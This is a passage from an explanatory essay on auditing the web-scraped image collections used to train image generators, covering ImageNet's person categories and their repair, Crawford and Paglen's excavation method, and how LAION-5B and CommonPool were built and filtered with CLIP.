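# Excavating Web-Scraped Image Collections to Audit the Training Data of Image Generators

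## How image generators get their training images

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a computer model that makes pictures from a written prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of images, each paired with text, usually taken from the public web. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of one such collection, argues that the collection's contents influence what a model can do more than anything else, and that few people have looked at them.

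Scholars in critical data studies, a field that treats datasets as things people made for a purpose, use a method called excavation. They read an image collection's labels, trace where the pictures came from and reconstruct its curation, meaning the choices about what to include or leave out. An audit is a systematic examination of a dataset or model against stated questions, using a method that others can check. The question here is whether excavation can serve as an audit of the collections used to train image generators.

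### Learning from pairs

Stable Diffusion, the generator whose training data outsiders know best, is a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to a picture from the collection. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption, and estimates the noise. The software compares that estimate with the noise it added, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and a prompt, and remove its estimate of the noise step by step until a picture remains.

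Other generators work differently. OpenAI's first DALL-E turned a picture into a sequence of codes and learned to predict those codes from the caption. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, observe that all these techniques depend on a large set of paired images and texts. Nobody labels which part of a caption refers to which part of the picture. The model learns what a nurse looks like from the pictures whose captions include the word "nurse", and if those pictures mostly show women, it can learn that pattern along with the uniform.

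### ImageNet and its labels

In the older kind of image collection, people checked the labels. The best known is ImageNet, which Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009 to teach computers to recognise objects. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into one set per concept, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate categories. They searched Flickr and the general web for pictures of each concept and labelled each picture provisionally. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then reviewed the labels. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the workers only confirmed whether the named object was in the picture and had no alternative labels to choose from.

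Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. A yearly contest used 1,000 of those categories, and many papers use "ImageNet" to mean the contest's training set of about 1.28 million pictures. Developers mostly used ImageNet to train classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, for example photographs into "dog" and "not dog".

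### From web page to training pair

Checking labels by hand is slow, so the collections used to train image generators use the text that already appears beside pictures on the web. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit, built the most influential of these collections. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in detail.

LAION started from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A snapshot from around 2022 covered about 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched data extracted from the code of these pages for IMG tags, which mark where a picture goes and give the address of the image file. An IMG tag may also include alt text, a description that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors and that search engines use to index the page. LAION kept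 the tags that had alt text and used that text as the caption. These captions are often terse. For example, the best match in LAION-5B for the query "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset" is captioned "sun snow dog".

The software then sorted the captions by language, and about 300 small rented machines downloaded the pictures. LAION dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than five kilobytes, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. That left roughly 50 billion pairs. Many were useless because the alt text could be a string of advertising keywords unrelated to the picture. There were too many pairs for people to check, so LAION used a model.

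### CLIP, the model that does the choosing

That model was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP measures how well a text fits an image, but doesn't generate anything itself. It makes the comparison by turning both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. Two photographs of beagles, for example, have much closer embeddings than a photograph of a beagle and a photograph of a bus timetable.

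Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, explain how CLIP learns this arrangement. The training software takes a batch of *N* image-text pairs and computes the similarity of all *N* × *N* possible combinations. It then adjusts the model so that similarity rises for the *N* true pairs and falls for the *N*² − *N* false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step set the true pairs against about a billion false combinations. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *u* and *v*:

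$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For an image and its caption, this value is called the CLIP score.

For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English image-text pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28 and all other pairs with a score below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the 50 billion pairs. A tiny change in these cut-offs would add or remove hundreds of millions of pairs. They employed no crowdworkers and inspected samples and statistics rather than each pair. They acknowledge that filtering with CLIP passes its flaws and biases on to the dataset.

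Those flaws are hard to trace because CLIP had its own training data. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included frequent words from English Wikipedia and every WordNet category, so CLIP's training data also drew on the vocabulary behind ImageNet. OpenAI has not released the pairs, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot examine the data that taught CLIP to match images with text.

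### Safety tags, and release as a list of addresses

LAION ran more classifiers over the remaining pairs. One gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for being "NSFW" (not safe for work, meaning pornographic or sexualised), and another scored the chance of a watermark. LAION tried to filter out illegal images but deliberately kept offensive ones, with tags, reasoning that researchers need to study them and that users can decide for themselves what to exclude. It warns that the tags are imperfect and can't be relied on to produce a truly safe subset.

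LAION published a table without the images themselves. Each row covers one pair and gives the image's address, caption, height and width, CLIP score and the classifiers' scores. Anyone who wants the images must download them from the original websites, which Schuhmann and colleagues estimated would take ten machines about a week. The addresses are useful to an auditor because they preserve part of each image's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it reached the dataset. But websites often delete and replace images, so someone who downloads the collection today gets fewer of the original images than a developer did in 2022.

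*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) distinguishes the raw dataset, before CLIP filtering, from the filtered dataset. LAION did not save its raw data, so the published table has no record of the roughly nine in ten pairs that CLIP rejected.

### The collections that recur

LAION's first large release was LAION-400M. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report 413 million pairs and a stricter CLIP cut-off of 0.3, which they chose by looking at examples. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs in three parts: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with captions, often product or place names, whose language the software could not determine. Developers seldom use all of LAION-5B. LAION created subsets of it, such as LAION-High-Resolution, with 170 million images, and LAION-Aesthetics, for which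 a model trained on human ratings selected pictures that people would probably find attractive. LAION-Aesthetics exists in several versions, including one of 120 million images described by Schuhmann and colleagues and one of 600 million described by Buschek and Thorp.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 LAION (2024) issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs.

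CommonPool, which is larger still, came out in April 2023 as part of DataComp, a competition in which participants try to select the best training set from the same pool of pairs. Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion of them and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They deleted sexual content, which LAION had only tagged, along with obscene or threatening text. This filtering removed about 19% of the pairs and left 13.6 billion. They then removed near-copies of the competition's test images and randomly selected 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs. They also ran a face detector so that the download software can blur faces.

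CommonPool comes with CLIP scores, but no CLIP cut-off was applied to it. Participants do the filtering, so an auditor can apply a filter to CommonPool and see exactly what it removes.

| Collection | First release | Makers | Size | Text with each image | Known use in generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | Deng and colleagues | 14.2 million images (2014) | WordNet category, checked by hand | Mainly served to train classifiers |
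| LAION-400M | 2021 | LAION | 413 million pairs | Alt text | Imagen |
| LAION-5B | 2022, reissued 2024 | LAION | 5.85 billion pairs, now 5.5 billion | Alt text | Stable Diffusion, Midjourney |
| CommonPool | 2023 | DataComp researchers | 12.8 billion pairs | Alt text | None confirmed |

LAION advised against putting models trained on LAION-5B into products without careful study of their biases, but developers used the dataset for products anyway. Stable Diffusion trained on its English part, high-resolution subset and aesthetic subset. Midjourney trained partly on LAION-5B and, according to Buschek and Thorp, used the 600-million-image aesthetic subset for fine-tuning (adjusting the model after its main training). Schuhmann and colleagues say Google's Imagen trained on a subset of LAION-400M, while *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) names LAION-5B. The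 difference is small, since Schuhmann and colleagues regard LAION-400M as an earlier release of part of LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues reported 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, but could not establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool.

All three of those generators date from 2022. The leading ones in late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT Images 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared them in four tests and found no overall winner. In 2024, LAION listed OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini among the models whose makers do not disclose their data, how they compose it, or both. Hong and colleagues also write that companies often keep their training data private. When they do, an audit of LAION-5B examines a substitute for the actual training set.

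### What an auditor measures

Much of the evidence about these collections comes from detectors, which are classifiers that flag items as belonging to a category such as nudity or hate speech. Auditors usually want to know the prevalence, the share of items that really belong to the category. If 20 images in a collection of 1,000 show nudity, its prevalence is 2%. A detector gives only the share of items it flagged, and it misses some items that belong to the category and flags some that don't.

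Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the detector flags. The face detector behind CommonPool makes a handy example. In a test by the dataset's makers, which Hong and colleagues cite, it had a precision of about 76% and a recall of about 91%. Of every 100 "faces" it marked, then, 24 were something else, and of every 100 real faces it missed nine. With both figures in hand, an auditor can correct a raw count:

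prevalence = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the missed cases. If a detector with those two figures flagged 3% of a collection, the true prevalence would be about 2.5%. The correction works only if the detector has the same precision and recall on the collection as on the test images.

Without such figures, counts from different detectors cannot be compared. LAION's classifier flagged 3% of LAION-5B as NSFW, and DataComp's filters flagged 19% of DataComp's downloads. But DataComp's filters also checked the captions, and they ran on pairs that had not been filtered with CLIP. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which collection holds more sexual material.

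### Auditing the data and auditing the model

An auditor who wants to know how a generator depicts doctors can find every training image whose caption mentions a doctor and count who appears in those images. Alternatively, the auditor can prompt the generator with "a doctor" a thousand times and count who appears in the results.

The prompting approach works even when the developer keeps the data secret, and it measures what users see. But it covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. It also doesn't show whether a pattern came from the pretraining data (the large collection used in the main training), later fine-tuning, or a filter the company placed between the user and the model.

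Examining the training data can reveal things that nobody would have thought to prompt for, and many models may be trained on the same collection. Hong and colleagues therefore argue for addressing problems in the data rather than in each model. They also concede that personal information in a training set may never appear in a model's output. A finding about the data is evidence about a generator only to the extent that someone has shown it carries over into the generator.

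Researchers developed excavation on collections like ImageNet, where a patient reader can read all 21,841 categories and each label came from a documented procedure. LAION-5B has about 400 times as many images as ImageNet, and CommonPool has about 900 times as many. Neither has a list of categories, only captions that people wrote for their own purposes. It is unclear whether excavation can work on collections this large without category labels.

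## Excavation as a way of reading a labelled image collection

Excavation takes its name from *Excavating AI*, an essay that the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put online in September 2019. The essay accompanied *Training Humans*, an exhibition in Milan of photographs from computer vision datasets. Crawford and Paglen call their method an archaeology of datasets. Over two years they went through hundreds of image collections, catalogued the principles and values behind them, and asked what the makers had assumed about normal life. A journal version followed in 2021.

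Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers. The top layer is the taxonomy, the full set of categories and how they nest. The next is the individual categories, such as "apple", and the lowest is the individual pictures, each with its label. They hold that all three layers are political, because at each one somebody decides what a picture, or the person in it, counts as. Their main example is the "person" branch of ImageNet.

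### Reading ImageNet's people

ImageNet's makers took both their words and their hierarchy from WordNet. In that hierarchy, a chair is a kind of seat, a seat is a kind of furniture, and so on up to one of nine top-level branches. Excavating a taxonomy means looking at where its makers put things, and a reader can find faults this way without looking at the photographs. The category for the adult body splits only into male and female. An old word for intersex people sits under "bisexual", which sits under "sensualist", so whoever filed it there treated a physical trait as a sexual appetite. Crawford and Paglen compare this with the Library of Congress, which until 1972 catalogued books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes".

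The person branch had 2,832 categories (Crawford and Paglen count 2,833) and nearly 1.2 million pictures, about 8% of ImageNet. The largest category was "gal", with 1,664 pictures, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Many categories named a job, a nationality or a race. Others were judgemental, including "bad person", "hypocrite", "loser", "kleptomaniac" and many slurs. Crawford and Paglen object that ImageNet treats all nouns alike, even those that express judgements or name things that can't be seen. For example, it had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although the difference in rank isn't visible in a person's appearance.

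Some faults are visible only when you look at the pictures. A woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, with an arm around her pregnant stomach, is labelled "snob". A child in sunglasses is labelled "failure, loser", and a toddler in torn clothes, clutching a dirty doll, is labelled "toy".

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a team that included several of ImageNet's makers, explain in *Towards Fairer Datasets* how such pairs got into the dataset. Image searches at the time were only about 10% accurate, so ImageNet depended on Mechanical Turk workers to check the candidate pictures. People asked whether something is in a picture tend to say yes, so with enough candidates, even a category with no particular look could collect some approvals. The search engines also skewed the selection by returning the most distinctive pictures first. The category "Bahamian", for example, filled up with people in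 traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

### ImageNet Roulette

Crawford and Paglen also wanted to see what a model would do with these labels. Leif Ryge, at Paglen's studio, developed the software for ImageNet Roulette, a website with a classifier trained only on the person categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a detector located any faces and the classifier assigned each one a category. The site then returned the photograph with each face boxed and labelled. If the detector found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

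The site spread quickly on Twitter. It labelled Barber (2019), who was reporting for WIRED, "a person of no influence", and labelled other users debtors and rape suspects. These results are limited evidence, because a classifier whose only possible outputs are ImageNet's person categories has to return one of them, so strange labels were certain to appear. The site let the public see categories that few people had looked at, but its results don't show how often a working system would apply them. Barber noted that most of the person labels were rarely used. The contest subset, which most research used, has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

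On 17 September 2019, in the middle of this attention, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures of people. Yang and colleagues had begun the project in September 2018, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted their paper that August, which is too early to credit ImageNet Roulette with the removal. The two groups were in contact, though, and Crawford and Paglen's acknowledgements thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team.

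### The argument against repair

Crawford and Paglen did not think that deleting labels would solve the problem. Their reasoning, which they spread over the whole essay, goes roughly like this:

1. A picture does not fix its own meaning. People read it differently depending on its label, its setting and who they are.
2. Whoever sorts and labels pictures of people therefore decides what those people count as, and that is a political act.
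3. A labelled training set takes the opposite for granted. It assumes that each concept is fixed, that everything under it shares an essence, and that software can find this essence in the pixels.
4. Many categories of people have no visible essence. To look for one revives physiognomy, the discredited belief that character shows in the face.
5. No neutral set of categories exists. Deleting offensive words or balancing the people by skin tone replaces some judgements with others, so there is no easy technical fix.

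The claim about meaning is sound, but it applies much more to some labels than to others. Crawford and Paglen say that "apple" is a more solid noun than "health". Similarly, anyone can see a scuba diver's equipment in a photograph, but not a debtor's bank balance.

The claim about essences is too strong as an account of how classifiers learn, because a classifier only needs some regularity in the pictures. Yang and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 700 pictures from each of 143 person categories and tested it on 200 more. Its accuracy was 92% for "black belt", which has an obvious look, and 20.5% for "conversational partner", which doesn't. But it was also 89% for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Search engines had returned pictures of old artefacts, which are easy to tell from people, and some workers had approved them. High accuracy is therefore no evidence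 that a category of people is visually real. This makes Crawford and Paglen's worry about physiognomy more serious, since a developer could mistake an accident of how the pictures were collected for a discovery about faces.

Their example for the last step is IBM's Diversity in Faces. Critics had shown that IBM's facial recognition often failed on darker-skinned people, and IBM responded with a balanced dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs. To measure diversity, IBM added facial symmetry and skull shape to age, gender and skin tone. It kept gender binary and used people's photographs without asking them. The fix introduced new judgements, some with an ugly history in race science.

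However, one bad repair doesn't show that every repair must fail. If its premises are true, the argument shows that no repair can make a dataset neutral, but it doesn't rule out repairs that make one less harmful. The phrase "no easy technical fix" also allows for difficult fixes.

### What the ImageNet team removed

In 2009, ImageNet's makers removed the categories that were labelled offensive in WordNet's definitions, but many other offensive categories remained. Yang and colleagues later had 12 graduate students, from four countries of origin, read the name and definition of every person category. The students marked slurs and profanity as offensive, and marked a category as sensitive if it could hurt someone when misapplied, as labels for religion, nationality or sexual orientation can. They were instructed to reject a category if in doubt.

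The team then asked which of the remaining categories a photograph could show. Crowdworkers rated each one from 1 to 5 for imageability, a term from psycholinguistics for how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The team recommended against training on any category that averaged below 4.

| Outcome | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
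| Left | 158 | 133,697 |
| Whole person branch | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The 600,040 pictures in the 2019 announcement were only the unsafe group. The 2021 version of ImageNet leaves out both rejected groups, which total more than a million pictures.

The ImageNet team conceded much of Crawford and Paglen's case when it rejected 94% of the person categories, and it conceded some of the rest as well. Yang and colleagues write that "safe" means only that the word itself is inoffensive, not that anyone can or should infer the label from a photograph. They admit that imageability is a stand-in for what they wanted to measure. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 for imageability, presumably because raters pictured a daughter they knew, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. The team also wonders whether "bridegroom" should stay.

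They also tried the balancing that Crawford and Paglen distrust. Crowdworkers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 of the remaining categories. On average, 6.2% of the annotations for skin colour were "dark". The team proposed a web tool that would drop pictures of over-represented groups until a category reached a chosen mix. The team kept the annotations private because a wrong one could distress the person in the picture. It let users choose the mix, such as equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in a census, which amounts to agreeing that no mix is neutral.

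### What was left in 2021

Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the repaired version in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. The repair was a response to Crawford's own criticism, so the study isn't an independent test, but much of it consists of counts that others can repeat.

The dataset still contained 25,593 pictures from the removed categories, because they also had other labels. Some of the label changes were harmless, such as "songstress" to "singer". But pictures from "cover girl" now appeared only as "G-string", and pictures from "lover" as "bosom". Among the 158 surviving categories, "model" consisted mostly of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic, and "sleeper" included people photographed asleep on trains without their knowledge.

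The students judged words, although Luccioni and Crawford write that they judged whether images were offensive. This explains the result better than the concept of safety, which Luccioni and Crawford blame, because "model" is a harmless word and reviewing category names can't reveal what is filed under them. The repair changed the upper two layers and left the pictures mostly untouched.

Some of their readings are less rigorous. They report that "rapper" contains only images of Black men, but they don't give a sample or a procedure. Yang and colleagues did, and their workers had marked dark skin in 66.4% of the "rapper" pictures they sampled. The two statements could both be true, since skin colour isn't race.

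Their most practical finding is that repairing the official copy of ImageNet had almost no effect on what developers trained on. They looked at 65 models in a popular library of pretrained vision models, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Twenty dated from after the repair, but only one of the 65 had used the repaired version. The rest relied on older copies or on in-house versions at companies such as Google and Microsoft. The old person categories were therefore used more than the contest subset suggests. Crawford and Paglen had warned in 2019 that taking a dataset offline doesn't recall the copies.

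### Lyons's objection

Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science, made JAFFE, another collection in the Milan exhibition, with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. It contains photographs of ten Japanese women posing seven facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen use it to introduce their three layers and describe it as a training set for emotion-recognition software. They find several assumptions in it, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a face reliably reveals which one a person feels.

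Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, replies that he and his colleagues assumed none of this. They took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive faces. They described the expressions as posed, attached a file with a warning about the labels, and did not train an algorithm in their original article. Other researchers later used JAFFE for machine learning, beginning with a collaboration that Lyons joined. He says the essay lumps together constructed datasets, which researchers photograph for a purpose and with consent, and scraped datasets, which they gather in bulk from the internet.

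Lyons is defending his own work, but the documents he cites can be checked. He is right about what JAFFE's makers intended. He is less fair in suggesting that Crawford and Paglen took the expressions for real feelings, since they also call the expressions performed. People who later built emotion detectors with JAFFE may well have made the assumptions that Crawford and Paglen list, but that would be a finding about those users, and the photographs and labels alone can't establish it. Lyons doesn't dispute what the essay reports about ImageNet's labels.

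His other objection is about consent. The women in JAFFE had agreed to non-commercial research use. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons counts more than a hundred JAFFE images in the exhibition and says nobody had permission to show them. Visitors' photographs of the display spread online, and one that clearly showed a woman's face was on sale at Getty Images until Lyons got it taken down. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised themselves could ask to have their picture removed, but Lyons answers that consent has to come beforehand. The same objection applies to any excavation that displays people's faces without consent, even to criticise that practice. In November 2021 the editor of the journal that had published the essay removed one of its figures and replaced part of another, citing copyright and consent concerns.

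### Genealogies, archives and datasheets

Crawford and Paglen could have avoided the mistake about JAFFE's purpose by reading its documentation or asking its makers. A related method starts with those sources. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose a genealogy of datasets, a term they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault, and name Crawford and Paglen's essay as a large part of their motivation. They ask how developers justify their decisions, what circumstances produced a dataset, how it became an authority in its field, and what routines govern data work today. Studying the justifications requires published papers and documentation, the circumstances require interviews with the makers, the authority requires citation patterns, and the routines require fieldwork in laboratories. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Hanna, Amironesei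 and Nicole (2021) applied the approach to ImageNet, which they treat as infrastructure that researchers build on and stop noticing.

An excavator who finds the label "snob" on a photograph of a sleeping woman can conclude that the dataset treats snobbery as visible. A genealogist would still want to know why a team of engineers thought a dictionary of English was the right list of things to photograph, and why thousands of other researchers accepted that choice.

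In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru focus more on how to collect than on how to criticise. They compare dataset makers with archivists, who write down a mission and a collecting policy and choose material accordingly. They ask what should enter a collection and who should decide, questions to be answered with a policy.

In a datasheet, a format Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about why and how they built it, so that others can judge whether it suits their purpose. A datasheet is limited by what its makers know about their data. ImageNet's makers could have truthfully stated in 2009 that they had used WordNet's nouns, removed those marked as offensive and paid people to check every picture, but nobody would have learned about the sleeping woman from those answers.

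### The audit that ended Tiny Images

None of these methods produces a count. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) combined reading with counting, starting with ImageNet's contest set of 1,000 categories. Prabhu and Birhane ran existing models over the pictures to estimate how many people each one showed, their age and gender, and how likely the picture was to be pornographic. They then used the scores to decide what to inspect by hand.

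One model found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. Another, more prone to false alarms, found 132,201 people in the training pictures alone. Both figures now look far too low. Luccioni and Crawford report that the ImageNet team later ran a commercial face detector over a slightly larger version of the set, had people check the results, and found 562,626 faces, with at least one face in 17% of the pictures. Prabhu and Birhane call the classification of gender from appearance scientifically flawed, but they used it because they had no other way to count at that scale. Later audits of bias have the same problem.

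The search for sexual content worked better because people made the final decision. Five categories had notably high average scores: bikini, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, miniskirt and brassiere. In these categories, Prabhu and Birhane confirmed 62 pictures that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or had been taken up women's skirts or covertly on beaches. That count is a minimum, since they hand-checked only where the models' scores were high. They could identify women in such pictures by name, including teachers and medical professionals, using a reverse image search engine. They gave the details only to the dataset's curators, which is a more careful way to handle the problem that Lyons raised.

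Prabhu and Birhane then turned to 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT researchers had built in 2008. It held 79 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, that software had gathered from the web for about 76,000 WordNet nouns. Several of the nouns were racist or misogynistic slurs, each with its own set of pictures. Prabhu and Birhane recommended deleting those categories, as the ImageNet team had done with its own offensive categories.

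MIT went further and permanently withdrew its whole dataset after The Register, a technology news site, asked about the findings. The makers also asked people to delete their copies. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reproduces their statement that the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to recognise reliably what was in them. Even inspecting every picture by hand, they wrote, would not guarantee that all the offensive ones were removed. They could easily have deleted the slurs, but offensive pictures under innocent nouns would have stayed, as they later did in ImageNet.

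### What the method needs

Excavation can cover a large collection largely because a taxonomy groups the pictures under named categories. Twelve students could read all 2,832 person categories, and by rejecting 1,593 of them they removed 600,040 pictures, an average of about 400 per category. Reading labels instead of pictures let Prabhu and Birhane find the slurs in a collection whose makers thought its pictures could not be inspected. A hierarchy also records decisions that a critic can dispute, such as filing intersex people under "sensualist".

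The method also needs makers whom a critic can identify. Excavators attribute assumptions to people, and without documents or someone to ask, those attributions remain guesses. JAFFE's makers could correct a false account of their aims. ImageNet's makers could explain why a worker might approve the label "snob", and they could act on the criticism.

Finally, someone has to be able to browse the pictures, because the worst pairings of picture and label in ImageNet can be found only by looking at them. Crawford and Paglen chose striking examples and didn't estimate how common they were. A single photograph labelled "kleptomaniac" proves that ImageNet contained such labels, but it doesn't show whether one picture in ten or one in ten thousand was as bad.

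LAION-5B has identifiable makers, but they didn't write its captions, and it has no list of category names to read instead of the pictures. A reader who wants to excavate it has to start from the captions and the filters used to select them.

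## What can be read when web captions replace labels

The workers who approved the label "snob" for ImageNet were answering its makers' question about a word from a fixed list. The people who wrote LAION-5B's captions were writing for some other purpose, and their text was already on the web when LAION's software copied it. Schuhmann and colleagues write in the documentation that the dataset has no "hard class label".

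In a field guide to machine learning datasets, Ciston (2025) defines a label as a descriptor used to train a model, and counts captions as metadata, the supplementary information that accompanies an item, such as a photograph's date or file name. A web caption starts out as metadata, but training uses it as a label. This changes what an excavator can object to, because LAION's makers decided which captions to collect and which image-caption pairs to keep, but not what to call anyone.

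In 2024, Buschek and Thorp published *Models All The Way Down*, their reading of those decisions. Looking at each picture for one second would have taken them 781 years of full-time work, so they began by studying how LAION had made the collection.

### Captions and the websites they came from

Each row of LAION-5B gives the address of an image file, so anyone with the table can count image-text pairs by website. Buschek and Thorp found nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest, about one in forty. Another 140 million came from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations.

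These sites hold a lot of pictures and have reasons to supply alt text. Shopify's sellers write it to rank well in Google searches. Pinterest uses it as the visible caption, so its users learned to fill it in. SlidePlayer seems to add it automatically by copying the words on the slide. Some alt text describes the picture, as in "Garden center worker selling potted flower", but a shop's caption may be only a product and a brand, such as "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear".

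Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B contains less about how people see the world than about how search engines do. They are probably right that search engines influence the captions, and Schuhmann and colleagues also acknowledge that some alt text is search-engine spam. But the three websites supply only about 6% of the pairs, and Buschek and Thorp don't report sorting a sample of captions by purpose, so the share that people wrote mainly for search engines is unknown.

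Even the share of web images with alt text is uncertain. Buschek and Thorp put it below 40%. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, where only 22.1% of images lacked alt text, though 10.9% of those that had it had useless text such as "blank". Popular home pages are probably better maintained than the rest of the web. Whichever estimate is closer for Common Crawl, LAION-5B excludes images without alt text.

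Andy Baio (2022), in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, counted the websites that supplied 12,096,835 images, about 0.5% of the 2.3 billion on which Stable Diffusion first trained. The count used a search engine that Simon Willison built and describes in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. In this sample, 47% of the images came from 100 web domains. Pinterest supplied 8.5% of the images, blogs hosted by WordPress 6.8%, and Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters, 5.8%.

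Pinterest's share was about three times its share of LAION-5B as a whole, while Shopify's was slightly smaller. The sample contained only images that LAION's software had scored highly for attractiveness, so the difference suggests how much selecting images by that score changes the mix of sources.

A domain often reveals little about who made or posted a picture. In the same sample, 6,292 images came from the domain of ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, but another 2,740 with "artstation" in the caption came from other domains, including Pinterest. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, found the same problem in CommonPool. The 50 largest domains supplied about 45% of the English pairs they studied. Of the pairs from those domains, 27.1% came from content delivery networks, which store and send files for other companies' websites, and 18.6% came from website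 hosting services.

This happened because the makers of both collections chose to release the address of each image file but not the address of the page where it appeared. Lee and colleagues found that 60% of the pairs from the top 50 domains came from services whose terms prohibit scraping. But we can't tell from the terms of Amazon's storage service what a photographer who stores pictures there has allowed. The page would also help an auditor tell whether an offensive caption was an insult, a quotation or the title of a film. Lee and colleagues recommend that future collections include the page's address.

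### The CLIP cut-off

Buschek and Thorp found that 937,489,831 image-caption pairs, 16% of the collection, passed LAION's CLIP cut-offs by no more than 0.01. The cut-offs were 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. If LAION had set both 0.01 higher, it would have excluded all of these pairs.

Buschek and Thorp report that LAION arrived at these numbers by training a model on samples from Common Crawl and testing it against benchmarks such as ImageNet's contest set. ImageNet's categories therefore helped set the limits of a collection that has no categories of its own. They call this circular, because developers select training data with models that themselves learned from selected data. Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024) used this point to argue for more transparency about datasets under the EU's AI Act.

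Only 22,645 pairs in the whole collection have a CLIP score above 0.5. When Buschek and Thorp looked at pairs above 0.46, most of the pictures contained writing that the caption repeated. A very high score therefore often reflects matching words rather than a good description. This may also help to explain SlidePlayer's 72 million pairs, since a slide's alt text repeats what is written on the slide.

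CLIP computes the score from the image as well as the text, so what an image contains could affect its pair's chances of staying, and that effect can be measured. Buschek and Thorp therefore go too far when they write that what the images contain plays no role in what stays, though they are right that no person at LAION made the decision by looking at the content.

### Whom CLIP filtering leaves out

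LAION didn't save the pairs it rejected, so Rachel Hong and three co-authors used CommonPool to measure the effect of filtering in *Who's in and who's out?*. They gave each of the 12.8 million pairs in its smallest version a CLIP score and kept the top 30%, which was 3.84 million pairs scoring at least 0.243. Then they compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that survived.

CommonPool doesn't record who is in its pictures, so the team relied on stand-ins, starting with words about identity in the captions. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. The team had to set aside "black" and "white", which nearly always described clothes. Pass rates also followed gender stereotypes. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often if they mentioned a man than if they mentioned a woman,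 while those containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned a woman.

For the pictures, they ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It found faces in about 18,000, and the team used the roughly 11,000 that had exactly one face. Rekognition assigns each face a perceived gender. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more male faces than female ones. After filtering, there were 63.9% more. The change follows from the two pass rates:

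male-to-female ratio after = ratio before × male pass rate ÷ female pass rate

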